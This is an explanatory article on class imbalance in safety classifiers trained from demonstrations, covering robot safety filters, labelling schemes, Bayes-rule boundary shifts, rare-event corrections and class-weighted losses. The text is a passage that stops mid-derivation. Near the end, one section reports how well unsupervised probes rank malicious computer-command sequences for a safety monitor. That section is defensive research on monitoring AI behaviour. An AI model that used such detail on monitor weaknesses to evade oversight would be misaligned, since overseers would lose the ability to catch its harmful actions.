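# Class imbalance in safety classifiers learned from demonstrations

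## What is a safety classifier learned from demonstrations, and why are its unsafe examples few?

A safety classifier is a function that takes a description of a situation, such as a camera image or a planned movement, and labels it safe or unsafe. Engineers can write some of these functions by hand, such as a rule that a mobile robot is in an unsafe state if it is less than ten centimetres from a wall. Many kinds of harm are hard to define with such a rule, so a developer can instead train the classifier on demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by a person, an expert controller or another policy (any rule that picks the next action). Recorded behaviour mostly shows things going well, so the classifier has many safe examples to learn from and few unsafe ones. Most of the research comes from robotics, but classifiers that screen the output of language models have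 the same statistical problem.

### From recordings to a safety filter

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A hand-written rule would not work because the bag is soft and the cameras do not show where the sweets are inside it. So the researchers recorded 1,300 episodes, each a single attempt from start to finish. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, 150 were demonstrations of a clean grasp, and 150 were demonstrations that spilled sweets on the table. The team then labelled by hand the images that showed a failure, and trained a small neural network on those labels. Its input is a compressed version of each image, produced by a world model. The world model is a larger network that predicts what the robot will observe next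 if it takes a given action.

A classifier that recognises spilled sweets is little use alone, because it detects the spill too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used its output to train a second function, which estimates whether the robot can still avoid the states that the classifier labels unsafe. They also tested this approach in a simulated task, where the arm must lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the classifier flagged only the end, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while the second function flagged step 14, when they began to tip.

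Together these parts make a safety filter. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the result of the action that the operator or policy has proposed, and substitutes its own action if the estimated safety of that result is too low. It cut spills by 63.6 percent for an imitation policy that the team had deliberately trained on bad grasps. The filter depends on the classifier because it has no other definition of failure.

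### What gets a label

Whoever builds such a dataset must choose whether to label moments or whole episodes, and this choice strongly affects the unsafe share, the fraction of examples that are unsafe.

Suppose every time step is labeled, episodes last 100 steps, one episode in ten fails, and the recording stops at the failure. Ten episodes then give about 1,000 steps, of which one is unsafe. The unsafe share is 0.1 percent, although 10 percent of the episodes failed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses data of this kind. A person watches the policy and ends the episode when it becomes unsafe, so each failed episode yields exactly one error state. The watcher may stop the robot early, or mark a state from several steps before the failure, but the number of unsafe examples stays the same.

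Labelling short windows of time reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut 1,498 simulated drone flights into windows of 25 time points and labelled a window unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle during it. Their training data still had about 76 safe windows for every unsafe one, even though the obstacle courses were generated to be difficult.

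Labelling whole episodes takes less work, since a person gives one verdict per recording. The usual rule, set out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), is that an episode is safe only if every segment of it is safe. Longer episodes are therefore more likely to be labelled unsafe. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of a violation and recording continues after a violation, on average 1 percent of steps will be unsafe, but 63 percent of 100-step episodes will be.

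A filter has to judge individual steps, so someone must convert episode labels into step labels. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, asked an evaluator to judge segments of a recording. In the exact formulation, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe, which shrinks towards zero for long segments and makes training unstable. They instead copied the segment's label to every step in it, which turns the task into ordinary classification with some wrong labels. The only wrong labels are on safe steps that share a segment with an unsafe one. With plenty of data, the classifier labels a safe state unsafe if that state appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Only single-step segments are certain to prevent this.

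Copying an episode's label to every step makes the unsafe class much larger than the number of accidents would suggest. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put every step of every collision episode into their failure set, and got a ratio of nine to one in 200,000 samples. Their failure data can therefore include a robot crossing open floor half a minute before it hits something. They used the set to estimate how good a state is for the robot, which tolerates such steps better than a classifier would. *TraCeS* (2025) avoids copying by learning, from the episode labels alone, how much each step contributed to the violation.

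A third source of labels is what the expert avoids. If a skilled driver keeps going the long way round a patch of ground, the patch is probably off limits. Chirra and colleagues describe inferring constraints from experts who respect them as a separate line of research. The recordings then contain no unsafe examples, so any that the classifier trains on come from the learning algorithm, and the algorithm's designer sets their number.

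### Why failures are scarce

People who demonstrate a task try to do it well, so they produce few unsafe examples. Wang and colleagues note that experts driving a robot rarely bring it close to obstacles, where a safety classifier needs examples. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that the training data for robot arms that learn by imitation normally consist of successes.

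Producing failures on purpose costs money. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied the emergency stop of a two-legged robot, which falls over if someone just cuts the power. Testing whether the robot can stop safely from a given posture requires running the entire stopping procedure from that posture, and a failed trial may wreck the machine. They ran the trials in simulation. Xu and colleagues add that failures come in too many forms to collect them all. One trained policy, given the task of putting a square on a peg, dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted in various ways, or never picked it up. A dataset with a reasonable number of failures can therefore contain only a few of each kind. The *EigenSafe* (2025) dataset has 203 failure demonstrations, sorted into four types to ensure at least 50 of each.

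Even deliberate collection runs into the fact that an episode usually ends when it fails. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gathered their data by steering simulated agents and a surgical robot towards the nearest obstacle, or by nudging a gripper until it was likely to knock blocks over. The results still lean heavily towards safe behaviour:

| Task | Recorded transitions | With a violation | Unsafe share |
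|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block from among others | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |

A transition is one step from a state to the next. Every crash needs an approach, and the approach consists of safe steps.

Finally, a policy fails less as it improves, so it produces fewer unsafe examples as training goes on. A working filter speeds up this decline. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to run faster under a learned safety constraint, and about three times as often without one. This compares two methods rather than early and late training, but it means the constrained robot collected fewer falls to learn from.

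The severity of the shortage depends on the task. Sun and colleagues call failures of the emergency stop rare, yet when they sampled states evenly along the robot's normal movements, about 28 percent were unsafe in simulation and 35 percent in the data from the real robot. That is a ratio of two or three safe states to each unsafe one, a much milder imbalance than 76 to one. The robot had to reach over a cart, where a sudden stop often makes its upper body collide with something.

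Unsafe examples can outnumber safe ones early in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy then acts more or less at random and may fail in most episodes. If it does, most examples will be unsafe when the developer labels whole episodes or copies those labels to the steps. This is less likely when the developer labels each step separately. A policy that crashes on the fiftieth step of every episode produces only 2 percent unsafe steps if the recording stops there. Srinivasan and colleagues warn of a related distortion in networks that estimate the chance of a later failure. An early random policy follows even careful actions with reckless ones, so the careful actions look dangerous too. The researchers addressed this by training the network on data from policies that it already constrained.

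Long-lasting unsafe conditions can also shift the class balance. In Ayotunde and colleagues' second dataset, a person steered a legged robot through a forest, and a five-second window counted as unsafe if the robot was stuck during any part of it. They split the data chronologically, and the unsafe share was 24 percent in the training set, 53 percent in the tuning set and 13 percent in the final test set. The training share was a poor guide to the later shares, even though the data came from one operator driving over changing ground and not from a bad policy.

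### Losses, errors and the accuracy of doing nothing

Training a classifier requires a number that falls as the classifier improves. Researchers don't use the count of wrong labels because a small change to a neural network's parameters usually leaves every label the same, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust them. They instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or piecewise linear substitute for the count, and two such losses are common.

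For cross-entropy, let $y = 1$ for an unsafe example and $y = 0$ for a safe one, and let $p$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the example is unsafe. The loss on that example is

$$-\,y \log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. On an unsafe example, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.69 and an estimate of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Sun and colleagues point out that the predictor with the lowest expected loss gives the true probability of the outcome, even if each training label records a single trial that happened to succeed or fail.

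The hinge loss works on a danger score $s$, which is positive for "unsafe" and negative for "safe":

$$\max(0,\ \delta - s)\ \text{ for an unsafe example}, \qquad \max(0,\ \delta + s)\ \text{ for a safe one}.$$

The constant $\delta > 0$ is a margin. Once the score is on the correct side of zero by at least $\delta$, the loss is zero and the example stops influencing training. The margin prevents the network from scoring every example zero. Nakamura and colleagues trained their Skittles classifier with this loss, but reversed the sign so that positive meant safe. They averaged the loss within each class and then added the two averages (a class-mean loss). The later *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does the same. The simpler choice is a pooled loss, the average over all examples, which weights each class by its number of examples.

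In use, the classifier turns its score into a label by means of a threshold: anything above it is unsafe. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe example** | Correct safe | False alarm |
| **Unsafe example** | Miss | Correct unsafe |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe examples that the classifier labels safe, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe examples that it labels unsafe. A miss means the filter lets the robot continue into danger, while a false alarm means it blocks a harmless action. Some false alarms are unavoidable. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the case where a safe and an unsafe state look identical in the compressed input, so the filter can reject the unsafe one only by rejecting both.

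Accuracy, the share of all examples labeled correctly, combines the two kinds of error. Nakamura and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. One used images and the other used the car's exact position. Based on their figures, the position-based filter was slightly more accurate, at 98.0 percent against 97.6 percent, but it missed about 5 percent of the unsafe states, while the image-based filter missed just over 1 percent.

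About 22 percent of the states in that test were unsafe. When the share is smaller, accuracy becomes nearly useless. On a set of 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples, a classifier that labels everything safe is 95 percent accurate, but its miss rate is 100 percent. A classifier that catches 40 of the 50 unsafe examples and raises 57 false alarms is more useful, yet its accuracy is lower, at 93.3 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and of unsafe examples labelled correctly, ranks them sensibly, with 50 percent for the first and 87 percent for the second. On the drone training data, which has 76 safe windows for each unsafe one, labelling everything safe would be 98.7 percent accurate.

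## What does the ratio of safe to unsafe examples do to the classifier?

When most training examples are safe, a classifier needs stronger evidence to label a state unsafe. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of this effect. It also implies that the class ratio alone does not change how a well-fitted classifier ranks states from least to most dangerous. Classifiers trained on few unsafe examples often rank states badly, but usually because those examples are too few to learn from or cover only part of the dangerous region.

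### How the ratio moves the boundary

Let $x$ describe a state and let $\pi$ be the unsafe share in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the state is unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x\mid \text{unsafe})}{\pi\, p(x\mid \text{unsafe}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x\mid \text{safe})}.$$

Here $p(x\mid\text{unsafe})$ is how common the state is among unsafe examples, and $p(x\mid\text{safe})$ is how common it is among safe ones. The probability that the state is safe has the same denominator, so dividing the first probability by the second cancels it. Taking the logarithm gives

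$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{unsafe})}{p(x\mid \text{safe})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of "unsafe", which are zero when the probability is one half and positive when it is higher. The first term on the right is the evidence from the state. The second is the log of the class ratio, which is the same for every state. With 19 safe examples for each unsafe one, it is $-\ln 19 = -2.94$.

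Adding the same number to every state's log-odds keeps the states in the same order and changes only which ones are above zero. With equal classes, a state is classified as unsafe if it is more common among unsafe examples than among safe ones. With 19 safe examples for every unsafe one, it must be more than 19 times as common among the unsafe examples. Training with cross-entropy pushes the classifier towards these log-odds, since the true probability minimises the expected loss. The pooled hinge loss leads to the same boundary, although its scores do not estimate the log-odds.

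Suppose a single danger score $s$ describes each state. Safe scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unsafe scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The training set has 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples. This 5 percent unsafe share is realistic, as it is close to the 4.06 percent in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026), which combines three sets of robot recordings.

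For these two distributions the evidence term works out to $2s - 2$. The boundary is where the log-odds are zero:

$$2s - 2 - \ln 19 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19 = 2.47.$$

This cutoff is higher than the average unsafe score, so the classifier misses 68 percent of the unsafe examples, or 34 of the 50. It raises false alarms on only 0.7 percent of the safe ones. Its accuracy is 96 percent, one point better than labelling everything safe. With equal classes the cutoff would be 1, halfway between the two averages, and both error rates would be about 16 percent. The same calculation for other ratios gives:

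| Safe examples per unsafe one | Cutoff | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 1.55 | 32.6% | 6.1% | 87.3% |
| 19 | 2.47 | 68.2% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| 76 | 3.17 | 87.8% | 0.08% | 98.8% |
| 999 | 4.45 | 99.3% | 0.0004% | 99.9% |

The ratio of safe to unsafe examples is 76 in the drone data of Ayotunde and colleagues, and 999 in the earlier example of 100-step episodes labelled step by step. Accuracy improves with each row of the table, while the classifier becomes useless as a detector.

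The ranking, however, is equally good in every row. A standard measure of ranking quality is the AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example gets a higher danger score than a random safe one, which doesn't depend on the class ratio. The unsafe example's score minus the safe one's is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

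The high cutoff minimizes total errors on data with 19 safe examples per unsafe one, so it is not a malfunction. Lowering it to 1 on the same 1,000 examples would cut the misses from 34 to 8 but raise the false alarms from 6 to about 151. Accuracy would fall to 84 percent, while balanced accuracy would rise from 66 to 84 percent. Whether the lower cutoff is better depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms.

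The shift also does little harm if the classes hardly overlap. If the unsafe scores averaged 6 instead of 2, the cutoff at 19 to 1 would be 3.49 and the classifier would miss only 0.6 percent of the unsafe examples. This may explain why *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) found that the ratio had very little effect on performance when imbalance varied in isolation from overlap and the training set was large. The paper trained support vector machines, a type of classifier that minimises the hinge loss.

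Language-model classifiers show the expected shift. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that screens text for safety in a Taiwanese context. Its developers trained one version on data with the natural unsafe share of 7.2 percent and another on balanced data. The version with natural proportions raised fewer false alarms and had higher precision (a larger share of its alarms were correct), but it caught slightly fewer unsafe texts. A higher cutoff would produce all three differences. In the running example, precision is 71 percent at a cutoff of 2.47 and 22 percent at a cutoff of 1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all cutoffs, was only slightly higher for the version with natural proportions, so most of the difference between the two versions could come from where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

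### When the ratio in use differs from the ratio in training

Because the ratio adds a known constant, a developer can subtract it again. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, set out the correction for political scientists who study wars. Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries in particular years, of which only 1,042 were at war. Coding all the peaceful pairs is expensive, so they recommended keeping every war and a small random sample of the rest, then correcting the result. If $\tau$ is the share of events in the real population and $\bar y$ the share in the sample, the correction subtracts

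$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

from the log-odds. For a classifier trained on equal classes and used where 5 percent of states are unsafe, this is $\ln 19$ again. A state to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 then has a corrected probability of 0.05.

King and Zeng derived this for logistic regression, where the log-odds are a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant called the intercept, and only the intercept needs correcting. They showed the same for a neural network with a logistic output, where the correction changes a single constant in the last layer.

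The correction assumes that the training examples are sampled randomly within each class. King and Zeng describe a study that violates this assumption by taking its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the whole country. The patients also differ from the healthy subjects in having sought medical care and found the right specialist, so a model fitted to the two groups will partly measure access to doctors.

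Robot data can easily have the same flaw. The deliberate failures in *Recovery RL* came from steering towards the nearest obstacle, and a robot in ordinary use may fail in other ways. Pooling datasets creates a similar problem. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, one source consists overwhelmingly of safe samples, while another has a larger proportion of unsafe ones. A classifier trained on the mixture could learn to treat the look of the second source's recordings as a sign of danger. Subtracting one constant from every log-odds value would not correct this error.

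The derivation also assumes that the classifier has finished learning. At the start of training, when the classifier gives every example a probability near one half, each example has an equally strong effect on the intercept. In the running example, the safe examples together therefore push it towards "safe" 19 times as strongly as the unsafe examples push it towards "unsafe". *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites work that found that performance on the rare class drops early in training for this reason. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a classifier that ranks examples worse than the data would allow.

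### The number of unsafe examples

The ratio of safe to unsafe examples does not show how much a classifier can learn about the rare class, because a dataset with 76 safe examples for every unsafe one may contain ten unsafe examples or ten thousand. The same taxonomy notes that some surveys still call a dataset severely imbalanced when the ratio exceeds a fixed level, such as 50 or 100 to one. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) lists a small sample of the rare class as a separate difficulty from the ratio, and adds that such a sample may not represent the real distribution.

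King and Zeng found a bias that depends mainly on this number. With few events to learn from, logistic regression underestimates the probability of an event, even after allowing for the ratio. For a simplified model with one feature and a known slope, they approximate the error in the intercept as

$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi\,(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\bar\pi$ the average probability of an event. When events are rare, this is close to $-1/(2m)$, with $m$ the number of events. Fifty unsafe examples therefore lower the log-odds by about 0.01, whether the dataset has 950 safe examples or 95,000. Five unsafe examples lower them by about 0.1. Both are small next to the shift of 2.94 that comes from a ratio of 19 to 1.

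The bias arises because the best cutoff depends on where the two classes meet. Hundreds of safe examples show how high safe scores can go, but a few unsafe examples seldom include one with a low score. In the running example, the lowest of 50 unsafe scores averages about −0.25, while the lowest of five averages about 0.84. With so few unsafe examples, the unsafe class appears to start higher than it does, so the estimated cutoff is too high.

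Errors in estimated probabilities can be much larger than you would expect from these intercept figures. King and Zeng simulated datasets of various sizes, each with one normally distributed feature, and estimated the relative risk using both ordinary logistic regression and a version that corrects for rare events. The relative risk is the probability of an event when the feature is one standard deviation above its mean, divided by the probability when it is one standard deviation below. The table gives the average gap between the two methods' estimates. The number of events is the dataset size multiplied by the share of events.

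| Examples | Share of events | Number of events | Gap in relative risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | 5.5 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 53.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

The gap measures how far the correction moves the estimate. It shrinks steadily as the number of events grows, roughly halving when the number doubles. The dataset of 20,000 has by far the most extreme ratio, more than 600 to one, yet its gap is about the size expected from its 30 events. In further simulations, with 1,000 examples and 2.8 percent events, the corrected estimates of relative risk were also closer to the true values.

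Once safe examples far outnumber unsafe ones, adding more helps little. In the running example, with 50 unsafe and 950 safe examples, the uncertainty about the distance between the two class averages is $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/950} = 0.145$. Throwing away 700 safe examples would raise it only to 0.155, while adding 50 unsafe ones would cut it to 0.105. King and Zeng advise researchers who must pay for each example to collect at most about two to five times as many non-events (here, safe examples) as events (unsafe ones). They recommend keeping all the non-events if these are free, and safe demonstrations often nearly are.

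*A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* also attributes poor results to small samples, which contain too few examples of the rare class to infer its distribution. Support vector machines that did well on large imbalanced sets did worse on small ones.

The results are less clear for neural networks. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) tested whether its imbalanced image datasets gave worse results simply because they were smaller. Copying the rare images until the classes were equal improved performance in almost all cases. Copies add no new information, so the imbalance itself must have caused some of the loss in performance. Performance was still worse than that of a network trained on the full original dataset, probably because there were fewer distinct images.

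### What happens with unlimited safe examples

Recording more safe behaviour is easy, so a developer may want to know whether adding too much of it could keep a classifier from learning from a fixed set of failures. In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) worked out what happens to logistic regression when the number of rare examples stays fixed and the number of common ones grows without limit. The intercept keeps falling, in line with the log of the ratio of common to rare examples. Under mild conditions, the slopes, which determine how the classifier ranks examples, converge to finite and useful values.

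Owen's simplest demonstration has a single rare example at $x = 1$ and common examples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Common examples | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.575 |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.071 |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.011 |
| 10,000 | −9.71 | 1.002 |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.000 |

If the common class is normal with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, and the rare examples have average $\bar x$, the slopes approach

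$$\beta = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar x - \mu_0).$$

In the running example, where the average unsafe score is 2, this gives a slope of 2, which matches the coefficient of $s$ in the evidence term $2s - 2$. Adding safe examples without limit would keep lowering the intercept but would not change the ranking.

The formula uses only the average of the rare examples. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average changed the intercept a lot, but the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.9999. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that the variance of the limiting slope also depends on the rare examples only through their average.

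This can be a serious weakness in a safety classifier. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and the classifier's only feature is its sideways position. If the robot crashes equally often into the left and right walls, the average crash position is the middle of the corridor, which is the safest place to be. The limiting slope is then zero, and the classifier learns nothing about which positions are dangerous. Balancing the classes would not help, because a straight-line rule cannot mark both sides as dangerous at any ratio. Owen suggests grouping the rare examples into clusters and fitting a separate regression to each. A neural network can learn both sides without this step, but a classifier with only one linear layer on fixed features is a logistic regression, so the result applies to it directly.

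Extreme imbalance can damage the slopes when Owen's conditions fail. If the common class has very heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are frequent, the slope shrinks towards zero. When the common examples came from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the slope fell from 0.12 with 10 common examples to about 0.00001 with 100,000. A straight line describes the evidence poorly in that case, and the ratio determines which part of the data it fits. The other condition is that the common examples surround the average rare one. If failures lie entirely beyond the safe behaviour, the slope grows without limit as safe examples are added.

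A finite dataset with few unsafe examples can cause a similar problem. Logistic regression has no finite solution if some weighted sum of the features perfectly separates the unsafe examples from the safe ones, which is more likely with many features and few unsafe examples. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* recommends penalised likelihood, a modified objective that gives finite estimates even with perfect separation and takes almost no extra computing time.

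### Which dangers the examples cover

A dataset can have plenty of unsafe examples but none from some part of the dangerous region. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) studies this problem separately from unequal class sizes. It defines the rare class as locally imbalanced when some regions of that class are missing from the data more often than their natural frequency would explain. Safety data are prone to this because a careful person who records failures will tend to record the ones that do little harm.

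In the running example, suppose that half of all failures in use are of a kind the training data doesn't cover, and that the classifier scores them the same as safe states. The AUROC over all failures is then the average of 0.92 and 0.5, or 0.71. At a cutoff of 1, the classifier misses 16 percent of the familiar failures and 84 percent of the unfamiliar ones, about half in total. Lowering the cutoff catches more of the unfamiliar failures but raises the false alarm rate on safe states by the same amount. More recordings of the familiar failures would improve the class ratio but would not help the classifier detect the unfamiliar ones.

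Coverage is also connected to the number of examples. According to the 2022 survey, rare classes often split into small clusters, so each cluster has even fewer examples.

According to *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, no general theory yet relates the class ratio, the geometry of the data and the classifier's error. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments, most of which change more than one variable at once.

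### A simulated car with more and more failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests how a dataset's make-up affects a safety filter. In the experiment, a simulated car drives at a constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. Every dataset included 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered the obstacle or any state from which a collision was unavoidable. The researchers added up to 1,000 trajectories of random driving, some of which hit the obstacle. They trained a failure classifier on each dataset and built two safety filters. The standard filter guards only against the failures that the classifier recognises. The uncertainty-aware filter also avoids states where the world model's predictions are unreliable.

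| Random trajectories added | States inside the obstacle | Safe states per failure state | Classifier accuracy | Balanced accuracy, standard filter | Balanced accuracy, uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no failures | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | about 250 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 90 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 52 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 14 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
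| 1,000 | 11.3% | 8 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

"Safe" in the third column means outside the obstacle, which is how the classifier's labels define it.

The classifier improved as the ratio became less extreme, but the dataset also grew. Going from 10 to 1,000 random trajectories roughly doubled its size and, if the trajectories are of similar length, raised the number of failure states more than fifty-fold. Each new batch of random driving also entered the obstacle from new directions, which improved coverage. The experiment supports collecting more random driving, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ratio. The researchers could have isolated the ratio better by keeping all 1,000 random trajectories and varying the number of expert ones, although even that would change how well the data cover safe driving.

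With no failures to learn from, the classifier still had an accuracy of 0.82, presumably because about 82% of the test states were safe and it labelled nearly everything safe. The standard filter's balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as a filter that ignores its input would get. The ratio was better with 100 random trajectories than with 50, but both the classifier and the standard filter did worse, so the ratio cannot explain the decline. Chance differences between training runs might explain it, or the particular random trajectories may have mattered more than their number.

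The uncertainty-aware filter used the same data as the standard filter, and therefore the same ratio, so comparing the two gives a hint about the effect of coverage. The uncertainty-aware filter was far better when the data contained no failures, but its advantage disappeared once 500 random trajectories covered the unfamiliar region. This suggests that much of the standard filter's poor performance came from states missing from the data. Part of it came from the world model, which also learned from the added trajectories, so the filter's scores are weak evidence about the classifier.

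### Varying the share of correct answers from 0 to 100 percent

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for telling from a language model's internal activity whether a statement is true, without using true or false labels. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Correct solutions correspond to safe examples here. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 percent and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a test set.

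Two of the methods train a probe, a linear function of the model's internal activations. Each solution appears twice, followed once by a word that affirms it and once by a word that denies it. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. The other uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the two versions differ most.

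Both probes ranked the test solutions much worse after training on only correct solutions than after balanced training. After training on only incorrect solutions, they did as well as after balanced training or better. The two training sets are equally imbalanced, so the difference evidently came from which class was missing. The training set that hurt performance, with only correct solutions, resembles ordinary demonstrations, where nearly every example is acceptable.

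Canavan and colleagues had expected the methods to perform poorly at both extremes. Before training, the methods subtract the average activation of all the affirmed versions from the activation of each one, and do the same for the denied versions. If every solution is incorrect, every affirmed version is false and every denied version is true, so the subtraction should remove much of the information about truth along with that about the final word. Canavan and colleagues describe the good performance on all-incorrect data as surprising.

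The log-odds derivation does not cover this effect of imbalance. In a supervised classifier, which is trained on labels, the ratio shifts the intercept. An unsupervised probe has no labels to identify which difference in the data matters, so changing the mix can change the direction it finds and therefore the ranking. The experiment shows that the mix can damage a ranking when labels are absent, but it does not estimate the damage to a safety classifier trained on labelled demonstrations. At the extremes, one class has no examples, so the ratio and the number of examples again change together.

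The same researchers ran a test closer to safety monitoring, in which methods ranked sequences of computer commands by how suspicious they were, with the aim of placing malicious ones above harmless ones. The training sets were 50, 99 or 100 percent safe. At 99 and 100 percent, no method that learned from these sets had an AUROC above 0.75. The researchers had 3,438 sequences in total, about a third of them malicious, and reserved a fifth for testing. A training set that was 99 percent safe could therefore contain at most about 20 malicious sequences, and this small number may explain the weak results as much as the ratio does.

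One method avoided the problem by training a probe on labeled examples of an easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, instead of on the command sequences. The probe's AUROC on the commands was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter language model, whatever the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training set, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, contrast-consistent search with balanced training data reached about 0.75.

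## How can the training loss be weighted by class proportion?

A developer can offset a shortage of unsafe examples by making each one count for more in training. A class weight does this by multiplying the loss of every example of one class. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, $n_S$ and $n_U$ the numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and $n$ their total. The weighted loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\Big(w_S\sum_{\text{safe}}\ell_i + w_U\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\ell_i\Big).$$

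Most schemes set the two weights from the class sizes. Only the ratio $w_U/w_S$ determines which classifier has the lowest loss, so several schemes that look different are equivalent.

### The weighting formulas

The pooled loss sets both weights to 1. The class-mean loss, written out, is

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{\text{safe}}\ell_i + \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\ell_i.$$

The class-mean loss gives each example in class $c$ a weight of $n/n_c$, where $n$ is the total number of examples and $n_c$ is the number in that class. *FOSSIL* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines the inverse-frequency weight as $1/(K p_c)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $p_c$ is the class's share of the data. These weights average 1 over the dataset, which keeps the loss on roughly its original scale. With two classes, they are half the class-mean weights. A third option gives each safe example a weight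 of 1 and each unsafe example a weight of $n_S/n_U$, the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. With 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples, all three make an unsafe example count 19 times as much as a safe one.

A softer rule raises the class ratio to a power $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, setting $w_U = (n_S/n_U)^{\kappa}$. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) notes that full inverse-frequency weights had performed poorly on large real-world datasets, and that other researchers had used the square root, $\kappa = \tfrac12$, instead.

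Cui and colleagues derived a softened weight from the idea that each new example of a class adds less than the one before, because it is more likely to resemble something already in the data. Suppose a class has $N$ distinct prototypes and the first $n-1$ examples have covered $E_{n-1}$ of them on average. The next example repeats a covered prototype with probability $E_{n-1}/N$ and otherwise adds a new one. Therefore

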